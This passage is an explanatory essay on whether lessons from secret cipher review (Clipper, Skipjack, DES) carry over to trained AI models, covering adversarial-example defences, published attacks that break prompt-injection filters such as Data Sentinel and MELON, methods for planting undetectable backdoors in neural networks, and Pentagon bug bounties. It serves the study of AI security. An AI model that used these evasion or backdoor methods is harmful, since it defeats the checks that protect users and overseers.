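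Critics could check little of this. David Sobel, a lawyer for the campaign group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, had asked for the documents behind the review. According to Sobel (1993), in *NIST Explains Clipper "Review"*, NIST replied that it held no such records and that any would be at NSA, where the work had taken place. NIST also said that the panel did not exist to give advice, so the law that opens advisory committees to the public did not apply. The panel was meant to let experts satisfy themselves about the cipher "in order to encourage widespread acceptance of it in the marketplace". Sobel opposed Clipper, but the words he quotes are NIST's. An agency that wants a product to sell has a reason to choose reviewers likely to approve of it, and the public could not see enough of the work to tell whether that had happened.

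### The flaw next to the cipher

The five reviewers knew that the chip's security depended on more than Skipjack. NSA staff had briefed them on the access field, and the reviewers listed it among the things they were investigating. But parts of the escrow system were still being designed, so they left their verdict on everything except the cipher for a later report.

In April 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs with no access to the classified design, wrote a paper showing that users could defeat the access field. After NSA staff visited the laboratory, he and a colleague posted an online summary of what they had learned, with NSA's agreement. The agency then invited him to its headquarters and let him take home sample cards containing a related escrow chip. When he asked, NSA said he could publish whatever he found.

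A chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid access field. This was supposed to stop people from using Skipjack without giving the government a way in. The field had 128 bits: 32 for the sending chip's serial number, 80 for the encrypted copy of the call's key, and 16 for a checksum, a value that shows whether the rest has been altered. The receiving chip did not have the sending chip's key, so it could check the checksum but not whether the encrypted copy was genuine.

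Sixteen bits have 65,536 possible values, so a field of random bits would pass about once in 65,536 tries. A user could have their own chip test random fields until it accepted one, then send that one with the call. The other person's chip would decrypt the call normally, but the field would be useless to officials listening in. In Blaze's other experiments, the chip correctly rejected a genuine field with a single bit changed and a field reused from an earlier call.

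The *New York Times* put the story on its front page. NIST (1994) replied that nothing in Blaze's paper "in any way undermines the security and privacy" that the devices provided, and that he had relied on the openly disclosed fact that the checksum had 16 bits. Both statements were fair but incomplete. An eavesdropper still could not read the calls, but the government had put escrow in the chip, and classified Skipjack to protect the escrow, so that the police could listen. Blaze showed that a user could get around escrow with an ordinary chip and no knowledge of the cipher. Yair Frankel and Moti Yung later described further attacks on Clipper in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

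Blaze was in effect a black-box tester. He found a flaw that nobody inside the programme had reported, although NSA's staff and the panel had far more information. The panel's interim report does not mention a weakness in the short checksum, though the panel may have noticed one and been saving it for the final report. Blaze had advantages many outsiders lack, including working hardware, contacts at NSA who answered questions, and managers who defended his right to publish findings about a product their company sold.

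The ACM, a society for computing professionals, convened a panel on encryption policy that included two of the Skipjack reviewers, Denning and Kent, as well as Sobel and an NSA official. In the panel's report, *Codes, Keys and Conflicts*, Landau, Kent and colleagues (1994) warn that intruders will look for a place where they can bypass a system's security altogether. They add that a sound cipher can fail because of how a system manages its keys. The Skipjack reviewers had tested a strong component, but the first public failure was in the component meant to give police access to encrypted messages.

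### Skipjack in public

NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. The next day, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) published their first results, "after several hours of analysis", in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*. The group, based at two Israeli research institutes, included Adi Shamir, one of the world's best-known cryptographers.

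Skipjack scrambles a 64-bit block of a message in 32 rounds. Cryptanalysts often attack versions of a cipher with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. Biham and colleagues found a differential attack on a 16-round version of Skipjack that was faster than trying every key. The attack was far from practical because it needed about 2⁵⁵ pairs of messages chosen by the attacker, but they wrote that Skipjack might not have "huge margins of safety".

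A second note, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*, followed on 30 June, and a third, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, on 2 July. The third covers a version that keeps all 32 rounds but omits three of its 320 XOR operations, each of which combines two strings of bits. The group could recover this version's key with about 500 chosen messages and the work of about a million encryptions, which took seconds on a personal computer.

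The result did not affect the real Skipjack, and it is hard to know how much it should count against the design. The group treated it as further evidence that the security margin was thin, but the designers may have put those three operations where they did because the cipher needed them there. Biham and colleagues also tried rearranging Skipjack's two types of round, which alternate in groups of eight. Groups of four were much weaker against their attack, and groups of five would have been open to a longer version of a later attack. Putting the other type first, still in groups of eight, was slightly stronger. NSA's arrangement was a good choice among those the group tried, which suggests that the designers understood its effects.

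The best published attack took longer. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir first presented it at a conference in 1999, and it appears in their paper *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005). It uses differences between blocks that can never occur, whereas ordinary differential cryptanalysis looks for differences that occur unusually often. They proved that if two blocks differ only in their second quarter when they enter round 5, they cannot differ only in their first quarter after round 28. The attacker collects pairs of messages whose encrypted forms might fit this impossible pattern, and rules out any key under which a pair would fit it. British codebreakers had used similar reasoning against the German Enigma machine, which never encrypted a letter as itself.

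In the 31-round attack, each pair rules out about 2³² keys. After 2⁴⁹ pairs, about one-eighth of all keys are left, and the attacker tries those one by one. The whole attack takes about 2⁷⁸ encryptions, a quarter of the work of trying every key. The table gives some of the attacks the 2005 paper lists and how long each would take at the speed of the panel's single Cray processor.

| Rounds attacked | Messages the attacker must choose | Work, in encryptions | Time at 89,000 encryptions a second |
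|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2²² (4 million) | 2²² | 47 seconds |
| 25 | 2³⁸ (275 billion) | 2²⁷ | 25 minutes |
| 26 | 2³⁸ | 2⁴⁹ | 200 years |
| 31 | 2³⁴ (17 billion) | 2⁷⁸ | 108 billion years |
| 32 (every key) | almost none | 2⁸⁰ | 430 billion years |

The attack on 31 rounds also needs 2⁶⁴ bits of memory, over two million terabytes. Biham and colleagues explain that it does not extend to the full cipher. With all 32 rounds, analysing each pair takes at least 2³² steps and rules out only 2¹⁶ keys, so the attack is slower than trying every key. They also mention a method that requires 2⁸⁰ steps of preparation, but it works on any cipher with a key of this length, so it is not evidence of a weakness specific to Skipjack.

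### What the panel got right

The panel's main judgments held up. Seven years after Skipjack's publication, Biham and colleagues still had no shortcut against the full cipher. Publication also directly tested the panel's claim that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy, because skilled people with good reason to embarrass NSA had the whole design and could not break it.

The panel said much less about how close Skipjack was to failing. Its report contains no results for shortened versions, while the public learned within a day that an attack could break a version with half the rounds. People choosing a cipher for the next 30 years would want to know that, because attacks tend to improve. The panel also relied on methods known at the time. Researchers had already used impossible events against particular ciphers, but Biham and colleagues say that nobody had a general method for building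 such attacks across many rounds. If NSA had such a method in 1993, it did not tell the public.

Skipjack's success is weaker evidence about the panel than about NSA. The cipher seems to have been sound, so the panel's approval doesn't show whether it would have caught a serious flaw. An approval is much more reassuring from a panel that catches most flaws. Suppose a secret cipher has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a panel always approves a sound one. If the panel would also approve one flawed cipher in ten, its approval cuts the chance of a flaw to about 1%. If it would approve nine flawed ciphers in ten, the chance only falls to about 9%.

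Five people who spend five weeks mostly reviewing someone else's evaluation would probably notice if it was shoddy, but would probably be worse at finding a subtle flaw that dozens of full-time evaluators had missed. The panel acknowledged its limits in the body of its report, but the executive summary gave its conclusions without them.

### DES and its two replacements

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) had both secret and public reviewers. IBM designed it and the NSA vetted it. The government proposed it in 1975 and adopted it as a federal standard in 1977, and anyone could study the algorithm. Landau and colleagues recall that critics thought the key was too short and suspected other weaknesses, but write that by 1994 the cipher had proven "remarkably resistant to public attacks".

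DES is good evidence that secret reviewers can be competent. NSA approved a cipher that withstood years of attempts to break it by people who distrusted the agency. But outsiders could find this out only because they had the algorithm. If DES had been classified, their suspicions might have lasted for as long as the cipher was in use. The critics were also partly right about the key length. Kammer said in 1993 that DES would remain effective for another five years, but that the government should start moving to a new cipher because computing power was expected to grow.

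Public study of DES also helped the panel that reviewed Skipjack in secret. Two of the panel's tests, for weak keys and for the symmetry that halves the work of a brute-force search, checked for defects that cryptographers already knew DES had.

When NIST asked for comments in 1992 on keeping DES, all 38 responses were in favour, and several organisations suggested that it start developing a successor. Kammer told the Senate that the government had already been doing so in secret, and that work led to Clipper. After Clipper failed, the government switched to an open international competition, which, according to Blaze, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) won in 2001.

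Blaze attributes Clipper's failure to more than secrecy, so the contrast with AES's success is not a clear test of secrecy. Clipper required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt calls at almost no cost, and it needed a growing database of keys that would have attracted thieves. He thinks escrow would have failed even with a sounder access field. Distrust of an unpublished NSA cipher was only one of the objections people raised in 1993.

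A cipher's survival is also weak evidence that the system using it is safe. Blaze reports that US investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Investigators had learned to get messages from the computers at either end, where they are readable, and Blaze doesn't think they had broken AES.

### What the record can prove

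Skipjack is almost the only cipher with a single key shared by both sides that NSA has designed and then released. In 2011, Blaze believed it was still the only one. The panel said that Skipjack was representative of a family of ciphers developed around 1980 for classified information, but outsiders could not study the rest of that family. The public record would look the same whether all of those ciphers were as strong as Skipjack or several had serious flaws that NSA quietly fixed.

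Skipjack was not a random sample either, because the government chose to publish it, and an agency is presumably more willing to release a cipher it trusts. The original reason for secrecy had also lapsed by 1998, since there was no longer an escrow system to protect.

Some failures of secret ciphers are missing from the record because the people who exploited them kept quiet. Kerckhoffs tells how Henri IV of France intercepted coded letters from his Catholic opponents to the Spanish government and had the mathematician François Viète work out the key. The king followed their plans for nearly two years. A cipher broken in secret still looks secure to its users, and a modern intelligence service that broke an enemy's cipher would have the same reason to keep quiet.

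Publishing a cipher does not guarantee that anyone capable will examine it. Kerckhoffs was appalled that French military schools recommended ciphers which, he said, a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. Those methods were in print, and a prominent general had called one group of them unreadable. Kerckhoffs thought the study of codebreaking had declined after the government closed the offices that used to open private letters. He wanted officers to learn to break ciphers, and he defended publishing his own attacks, arguing that France's enemies could easily find the same weaknesses. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who makes a similar point about modern software when he says that open code is safer only if people study it.

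Skipjack got far more attention than most published designs could expect. It had been a famous secret for five years, and two groups of leading cryptographers began analyzing it at once. A cipher that nobody had heard of might have waited years for careful analysis. This difference matters when applying the history to other secret designs, including trained models.

Public review can also be slow, and its results can be wrong. The second group to study Skipjack, which included Lars Knudsen, Matt Robshaw and David Wagner, reported attacks on versions with up to 28 rounds. In 2001 Louis Granboulan found a problem in several of these attacks, and only the 16-round ones still worked as described. Anyone relying on the results in the meantime would have thought Skipjack weaker than it was. But Granboulan could find the error because both the cipher and the attacks were public. Nobody outside the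 government could check the tests that the panel ran in 1993, whose records, if they survived, were at NSA.

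## Does the lesson of ciphers hold for trained models?

Skipjack kept its strength after NSA published it, and AES won an open competition. Hall and colleagues draw on this kind of experience to argue for more openness about AI. Applying it to a trained model such as the drone's detector requires four assumptions:

- The owner can publish the design and rely on a small secret that is easy to replace.
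- Designs get better when outsiders can attack them.
- An expert who has the whole design can find what is wrong with it.
- Publication does not itself damage the system.

All four hold fairly well for a modern cipher, but a trained model strains each of them in a different way.

### Weights are not a key

An army that loses a cipher key can issue a new one, and if the cipher is sound, the old key does not help the enemy read messages sent under the new one. The drone's detector has no equivalent of a key. Its weights determine what the network classifies as a truck, so they are both the design and what the owner most wants to hide. Replacing them means retraining the network, and the success of transfer attacks suggests that the new version would share many of the old one's weaknesses.

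Some researchers have tried to give models a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) follows Kerckhoffs's principle by assuming that the attacker may know the system's architecture and training data and may observe its answers, but does not have the key to a secret component. The proposal does not address an attacker with white-box access.

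*Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) describes a simple defense that uses a secret key. The owner divides every picture into blocks and shuffles the pixels within each block in an order set by the key. The network trains on shuffled pictures, and the owner shuffles each new picture in the same way before the network processes it. An attacker who doesn't know the order has trouble working out which pixels to change to fool the network.

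A block of *n* pixels has *n*! possible orders. A block of 4 by 4 pixels has about 21 trillion, or 2⁴⁴, and a block of 8 by 8 has about 2²⁹⁶, far more than Skipjack's 2⁸⁰ keys. But the number of keys is less reassuring here than it is for a cipher, because a cipher key that is wrong by one bit should produce nonsense, while a roughly correct pixel order may still let an attacker fool the network. The paper's tests used attackers who guessed keys at random, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who works out the order gradually from the model's answers.

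*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) sets two conditions for a secret key: the owner must be able to replace it easily, and nobody must be able to extract it. But replacing this defence's key is not easy, because the owner must retrain the model. The proposal also assumes that attackers never get the model's output for the correct key.

These conditions are harder to meet on a drone than in an office. The pixel-shuffling proposal keeps the key on the provider's server, but a drone that processes its own video must store the key with the weights, and an enemy who recovers the aircraft may get both. A tamper-resistant chip, like the one that held Skipjack, might protect the key. But similar hardware could in principle protect the weights too, and the owner would then need the key less.

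Language models can obey instructions that someone has hidden in a document or email. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, most of them at AI companies, tested two defences that depend on a secret. One defence, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the defence treats the text as an attack. Nasr and colleagues wrote text that passed this check every time and still redirected the model to the attacker's task. The model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

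The other defence, MELON, runs the model twice, once with the user's real request and once with a hidden dummy request. It raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. Automated attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with full details of its design. Hiding the design therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

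### Random choices as a key

A defence can also make random choices as it runs, such as how to alter each picture slightly before the network processes it. The attacker may know the method but not the next random choice, much as a codebreaker may know the cipher but not the key.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked defences with full access to the network. They knew how it made its random choices, but not which ones it would make. They did not need to predict these, because they looked for changes to a picture that fooled the network on average over many random choices. A similar attack fails against a sound cipher, because averaging over the possible keys does not reveal the message.

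Randomness can even make a defence weaker. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) advises designers of white-box defences to avoid randomness where possible. Suppose a defence fails at random on 5% of attempts. An attacker who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence without randomness gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so repeating the attempt doesn't help. Lucas and colleagues also found that such defences are easier to evaluate, and that removing the randomness from a truly robust defence does not make it less effective.

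The drone is partly an exception. Fresh random choices in each frame would make it harder for an enemy to hide a truck, because the detector has to miss it in frame after frame. But the same randomness would help an enemy who wants to trigger a false alarm, since that may need to work only briefly.

Hiding a random choice may bring little benefit in any case. In the game that Fenaux and colleagues analysed, hiding a random choice between a defended and an undefended model improved the defender's result by about a third of a percentage point. These defences may add some protection, but none of them can keep a system safe when everything else about it is known, as a secret cipher key can.

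### What outsiders found in published defences

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate which way to change each pixel to make the model's answer worse. These directions are called the gradient, and most white-box attacks follow it. Many defences from around 2018 worked by making the gradient useless, sometimes without their designers realising it.

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on a spoiled gradient. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, usually by replacing the spoiled part of the calculation with an approximation. Used alone, the six classified between 0% and 9% of the altered pictures correctly. The seventh still classified 55% correctly, but its pictures were handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than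 photographs.

If an attack works better without a model's weights than with them, the test that used the weights was faulty, because an attacker with the weights can do everything that one without them can. A developer's own tests can therefore make a system look safer than it is, even when the testers have full access.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. The share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether this had solved the problem by attacking 13 defences from three leading conferences. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed.

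Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues offered to share code or altered pictures with all 13 teams. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. The researchers chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random, but they chose them before knowing the results.

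Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in defences for language models. They broke 12 of them, most with success rates above 90%, although the designers of most had reported rates near zero. Their attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist requests for harmful content. Many of the designers had tested against fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

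Keeping a design secret did not prevent successful attacks. Four of the 12 defences were filters that try to spot malicious text. Three had published designs, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, was proprietary. An automated attack that could use each filter's scores and alarms succeeded more than 90% of the time against Model Armor and two of the published filters. It succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, the other published filter.

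Having many attackers also helped. More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break the defences. On a selected set of tests, the human attackers together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. The comparison is not quite fair, since it sets hundreds of people against one program, but an owner looking for flaws could also recruit a crowd.

These failures are strong evidence for independent review. The designers had full access to their own defences and good reason to test them properly, but missed weaknesses that outsiders found. If the drone's developer had adopted one of the broken 2018 defences in secret and tested it as its designers had, the Pentagon might still believe it worked.

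The evidence for full publication is weaker. Tramèr and colleagues needed the code, which some teams published and others supplied on request. Cleared reviewers could also get code on request. But Tramèr and colleagues picked their own targets from the published literature, and the person best able to break a classified defence might never hear of it.

### How much better have the defences become?

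Open review has been better at exposing false claims than at producing robust models. In Athalye and colleagues' study, adversarial training was one of two defences that did not depend on a spoiled gradient. A model trained this way still labelled 47% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Researchers have since improved the method with larger networks and better training.

Djilani and colleagues' tests on ImageNet show some of that progress. Attackers who had the weights fooled the stronger of two defended networks 26% of the time and the weaker one 44% of the time. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 47% from 2018, which measures accuracy rather than the attacker's success and comes from a different set of pictures. A 26% success rate is still a serious problem for anyone who has to rely on the network.

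Adversarial training also becomes hard to apply as models grow and protects poorly against types of attack that were not part of the training, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Other defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but it usually doesn't cover all the changes that are too small for a person to notice. No current defence combines a guarantee with practical robustness at a large scale.

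Cryptographers who broke weak ciphers in public eventually had AES to recommend, but AI researchers who did the same to weak defences have been left mainly with a method that helps but often fails. Their work is still useful to a military buyer, who can avoid paying for defences that have been broken.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

An expert can read Skipjack's 32 rounds and understand what each does. Someone who opens the drone's weights finds millions of numbers with no labels. They can run the detector and study its errors, so they could discover that it misses trucks on snow if they thought to test for it. A flaw that somebody has hidden on purpose is much harder to find.

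A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. For example, a contractor could train a detector that normally finds trucks but ignores them in any frame containing a secret pattern. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, set up a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether backdoors can always be detected. They imagined a client who hires an untrustworthy company to train a model. The company keeps a key that lets it change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no program that runs in a practical amount of time can do meaningfully better than chance at telling the model from an honestly trained one.

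They proved two main results. The first applies to any model but assumes that the client can only send it inputs and see its answers. The company adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a value that only somebody with a secret key can produce. If so, the component gives whatever answer the company wants. Unlike Clipper's short checksum, a digital signature is far too hard to guess. The proof assumes only that some calculations are easy to do but impractical to reverse, as does most of modern cryptography.

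A client who could read the code might notice the signature checker but still could not find an input that triggers it. The second result applies even when the client can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks.

In one of these networks, the first layer multiplies the input by random numbers and passes the results through a cosine function. Training sets only how much each result counts towards the answer. The dishonest company follows this procedure but draws the "random" numbers from a rigged source that contains a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every result from the first layer, which reverses the model's answer.

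Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone who could efficiently distinguish the rigged numbers from honest ones could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base new ciphers on the belief that these problems are too hard even for quantum computers. If that belief is wrong, the proof no longer shows that the rigged numbers are hard to detect, and the ciphers fail too.

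The result also limits tests of robustness. Suppose a training method produced only models with no adversarial examples. If a company could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them, every input to that model would have an adversarial example, but no practical test could distinguish the model from a robust one.

The theorem does not yet cover the kind of detector a drone would use. Its network has one hidden layer, and training leaves the random first layer unchanged, whereas a real detector has many layers and training adjusts most of them. The trigger is a precise digital change to the input, and nobody has shown that paint on a truck could produce it through a camera. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone with both the original and the changed input can subtract one from the other to get the key.

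### Newer proofs for deeper networks

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether general models could have backdoors that someone with full access could not detect. Two recent papers have made some progress on this question.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in common types of pre-trained image classifiers by changing a small number of weights and hiding the changes with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three published detectors did barely better than guessing, averaging 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance.

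The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has had similar noise added, not with the model the developer originally trained. It also assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard to solve. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points, and a buyer who knew how accurate the model should be might notice a loss near the top of that range.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger form of undetectability for some deep networks. The backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The proof again requires a random first layer that stays fixed during training, and the later layers must not exaggerate or flatten differences too much. This backdoor also has a different effect, letting its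 owner change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in the 2022 lattice-based backdoor. Someone without the key can efficiently produce adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. An inspector still can't detect the backdoor, but it gives its owner little advantage over an ordinary attacker who has the weights.

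Inspection is still useful despite these results, because outsiders can find accidental flaws and most of the crude backdoors that researchers have studied leave traces. But a clean report from an inspector cannot rule out a carefully planted backdoor, however much access the inspector had. The Skipjack panel could not prove that its cipher had no weakness either. Cryptographers, though, can hope that a better method will eventually find a weakness, while for some models there is a proof that no practical method will, if the proof's assumptions hold.

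Inspecting how a developer trained the model may therefore be more useful than inspecting the weights. The lattice-based backdoor depends on the company choosing its own random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply them and require proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. This works best when the client already knows how to train the model and only needs computing power, so it would help less when a Pentagon office hires a contractor for its expertise.

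The client can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by adding random noise to each input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that such methods can work under certain conditions. Keeping the amount of noise secret helps the client, because a company that knows the amount can design a backdoor to survive the noise.

### What publication gives away

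Hall and colleagues argue that a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack on it, and that publishing attacks teaches other designers what to avoid. They also want developers to state clearly what a system does not protect against, so that users know when to distrust it. They base their argument on decades of experience in computer security, and they discuss AI in general rather than weapons.

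That last recommendation is awkward for the drone. A statement that the detector is unreliable on snow or above a certain height would help its operators, but it would help an enemy planning a route just as much. Operators need the warning, but they can get it without it being published.

Hall and colleagues identify several ways AI differs from ordinary secure systems. The most important for the drone is training data. A cipher's algorithm contains no messages, so its designers can publish it without revealing any. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, so outsiders who have only the trained network can't learn much about how it will perform. Releasing the data would let them check more, but it may expose private or classified material.

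Releasing only the weights doesn't solve this, because weights can leak information about the data, and a public release can't be undone. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct training pictures or determine whether a particular picture was used in training. Both are easier with full access to the model. An enemy who had the drone's weights and a photograph of one of its own bases might be able to learn whether the developer had trained on that photograph.

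Hall and colleagues point to the same problem with anonymised data. Organisations published supposedly anonymous records, including Netflix viewing histories, and researchers showed they could identify people in them. Open research exposed the flaw and made organisations more careful, but it couldn't make the published records private again.

The other difference concerns metrics, the measurements that developers use to train or judge a system. People who know which measurement matters can change their behaviour to satisfy it. If the drone's owner published the score at which the detector alerts its operator, an enemy would know how far a camouflage pattern had to lower the score. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research, where publishing how a system works does not normally make it less useful. They still think metrics are worth disclosing, because outsiders who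 don't know what a system was built to optimise will misunderstand it.

It is also less clear whom a researcher should tell about a flaw. Someone who finds a hole in a web browser reports it to the browser's maker. If a model leaks its training pictures, the developer, the owner of the pictures and the people in them may all need to know, and their interests may conflict.

The fourth assumption therefore fails for the weights, data and thresholds, but it may hold for the methods. Hall and colleagues note that companies often use publicly tested ciphers inside products whose overall design is secret. The drone's owner could publish its training method and defences but keep the weights, footage and thresholds secret. Outsiders could then use the method to train a model on their own pictures and try to break it, which is close to what Athalye and Tramèr did.

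This would have a drawback, because an enemy who knows the defence can build a better surrogate, which made one attack about ten times as successful in Djilani and colleagues' tests. Since independent review is the part of the cipher lesson that applies best to AI, the owner has to weigh that drawback against the chance that the defence doesn't work at all and nobody inside has noticed.

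## What have the Pentagon's bug bounties found?

Independent testers broke most of the published AI defences they examined, so the owner of a military model has good reason to want them. The Pentagon has let some test its systems since 2016, mainly through bug bounties, and has published many of the results, most of which concern websites. The few exercises that involved AI tested chatbots, and none of the publicly known ones tested a model like the drone's detector.

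### How a bounty runs

The Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon unit staffed mostly by technologists on short tours from the private sector, ran the bounties until 2025. Its *Hack the Pentagon Bug Bounty Playbook* (2022) divides the work into four weeks of preparation, four weeks of hacking and four weeks of review and final repairs.

During preparation, the system's owner and a contractor agree on which addresses, applications or pieces of code the hackers may attack. *Hack the Pentagon For DoD Partners* (2022), the service's guide for owners, recommends that they imagine their "nightmare" outcomes and offer extra money for flaws that could lead to them. The contractor recruits hackers from its own lists and screens their backgrounds. The hackers can come from the United States, other NATO countries and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so the pool is much wider than the one for cleared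 work.

Once the hacking starts, the contractor triages the incoming reports, checking that each flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it. The contractor then pays the hacker at a rate the owner agreed in advance, with nothing for duplicates or mistaken reports. The owner's engineers begin repairs while other hackers are still looking for flaws. Owners can expect to spend $250,000 to $800,000 on each bounty.

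The service urges owners to open the live system instead of a test copy. In its experience, copies always differ from the original in small ways, so owners pay for flaws that exist only in the copy and may miss others that exist only in the live system. If a copied website is an unreliable stand-in, a surrogate model trained on different pictures is likely to be a worse one.

Owners also have to volunteer, and ideally pay. Under the guide's criteria, they should have engineers who can make repairs and managers who don't fear that a bounty will "show my superiors how vulnerable my product is". These conditions are sensible, but they mean that the published results come from unusually willing owners, since an office that wanted to hide its detector's blind spots would not apply.

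### Public websites

The first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016 on five public websites, including defense.gov. According to the Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016), the contractor HackerOne recruited 1,410 participants, and the first report arrived after 13 minutes. Participants submitted 1,189 reports, of which 138 described valid and unique flaws. The pilot cost $150,000, and about half of that went to the hackers.

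The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* reports that earlier penetration tests, in which the Pentagon had specialists try to break in, had missed all 138 vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that a crowd can find what a hired team overlooks. In *Hack the Pentagon & Bug Bounty 101* (2022), the Defense Digital Service attributes the difference to bounty hunters having more varied backgrounds than military red teams, using a wider range of tools, and earning more if they find more.

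The evidence that bounties are cheap is weaker. The Pentagon estimated that an outside firm would have charged over $1 million for a similar audit, but it did not commission one to compare. The $150,000 figure presumably excludes pay for the staff who stood by to fix the flaws.

Ash Carter, the defence secretary who approved the pilot, admitted in an article reproduced by the Belfer Center that "security through obscurity" was often his department's default. He thought there was good reason for it in many networks, but that more "friendly eyes" on some of them would help.

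The Army and Air Force soon held their own bounties. The first Hack the Army, in late 2016, produced 118 valid reports, according to International Business Times. HackerOne announced that Hack the Air Force, in 2017, was the first to admit foreign hackers, from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. One of its most successful participants was a 17-year-old American who reported 30 flaws.

Later events used much smaller groups. The U.S. Army's *The Facts* describes one in late 2019 in which 52 hackers from six countries searched public Army websites. At about the same time, 60 others attacked an Air Force virtual data centre, according to C4ISRNET's *Ethical hackers find hundreds of vulnerabilities during latest Air Force bug bounty* (2020). Forty hackers took part in a third Army bounty in early 2021, covered in the U.S. Army's *Latest Hack the Army bug bounty wraps up, increasing network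 security*. Hack U.S. ran for a week in July 2022 and paid only for serious flaws. Nearly 270 hackers sent 648 reports, of which 349 were "actionable", according to The Record's *Pentagon bug bounty program turns up nearly 350 vulnerabilities*.

| Bounty | Hackers | Valid flaws | Paid to hackers | Average per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | 1,410 | 138 | about $75,000 | $540 |
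| Hack the Air Force, 2017 | hundreds | 207 | over $130,000 | $630 |
| Hack the Army 2.0, 2019 | 52 | 146 | $275,000 | $1,900 |
| Hack the Air Force 4.0, 2019 | 60 | over 460 | $290,000 | $630 |
| Hack the Army 3.0, 2021 | 40 | 238 | over $150,000 | $630 |
| Hack U.S., 2022 | nearly 270 | 349 | $110,000 | $320 |

Sixty people found more than three times as many flaws in the Air Force's data centre as 1,410 people found on the first five websites. The smaller group may have been more skilled, the data centre may have been larger or worse defended, or the higher rewards may have kept people working longer. The published figures don't show which of these factors explain the difference.

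Bounties with well-known results may also be unusually productive. By 2023 the Pentagon had counted over 2,100 flaws from more than 40 bounties, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Department of Defense Launches Hack the Pentagon Website* (2023). The first Hack the Army and the first five events in the table account for about 1,300 of those. That leaves about 800 for the other 34 or more bounties, an average of about two dozen each, though the Pentagon may not have counted every event the same way.

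### The standing disclosure programme

Before 2016, someone who found a security flaw in a military website had no official way to report it and risked prosecution for looking. The Pentagon opened a vulnerability disclosure programme in November 2016. Anyone may take part at any time. The programme doesn't pay researchers, but it credits them publicly and occasionally gives them a sweatshirt.

The programme covered only public websites and applications until 2021, when the Pentagon extended it to every system reachable from the public internet, including databases and industrial controls. In *How the Pentagon learned to love vulnerability disclosure*, the programme's director, Melissa Vice, told The Record that the number of things to test went from 2,400 to about 24 million overnight. Classified systems were still off-limits.

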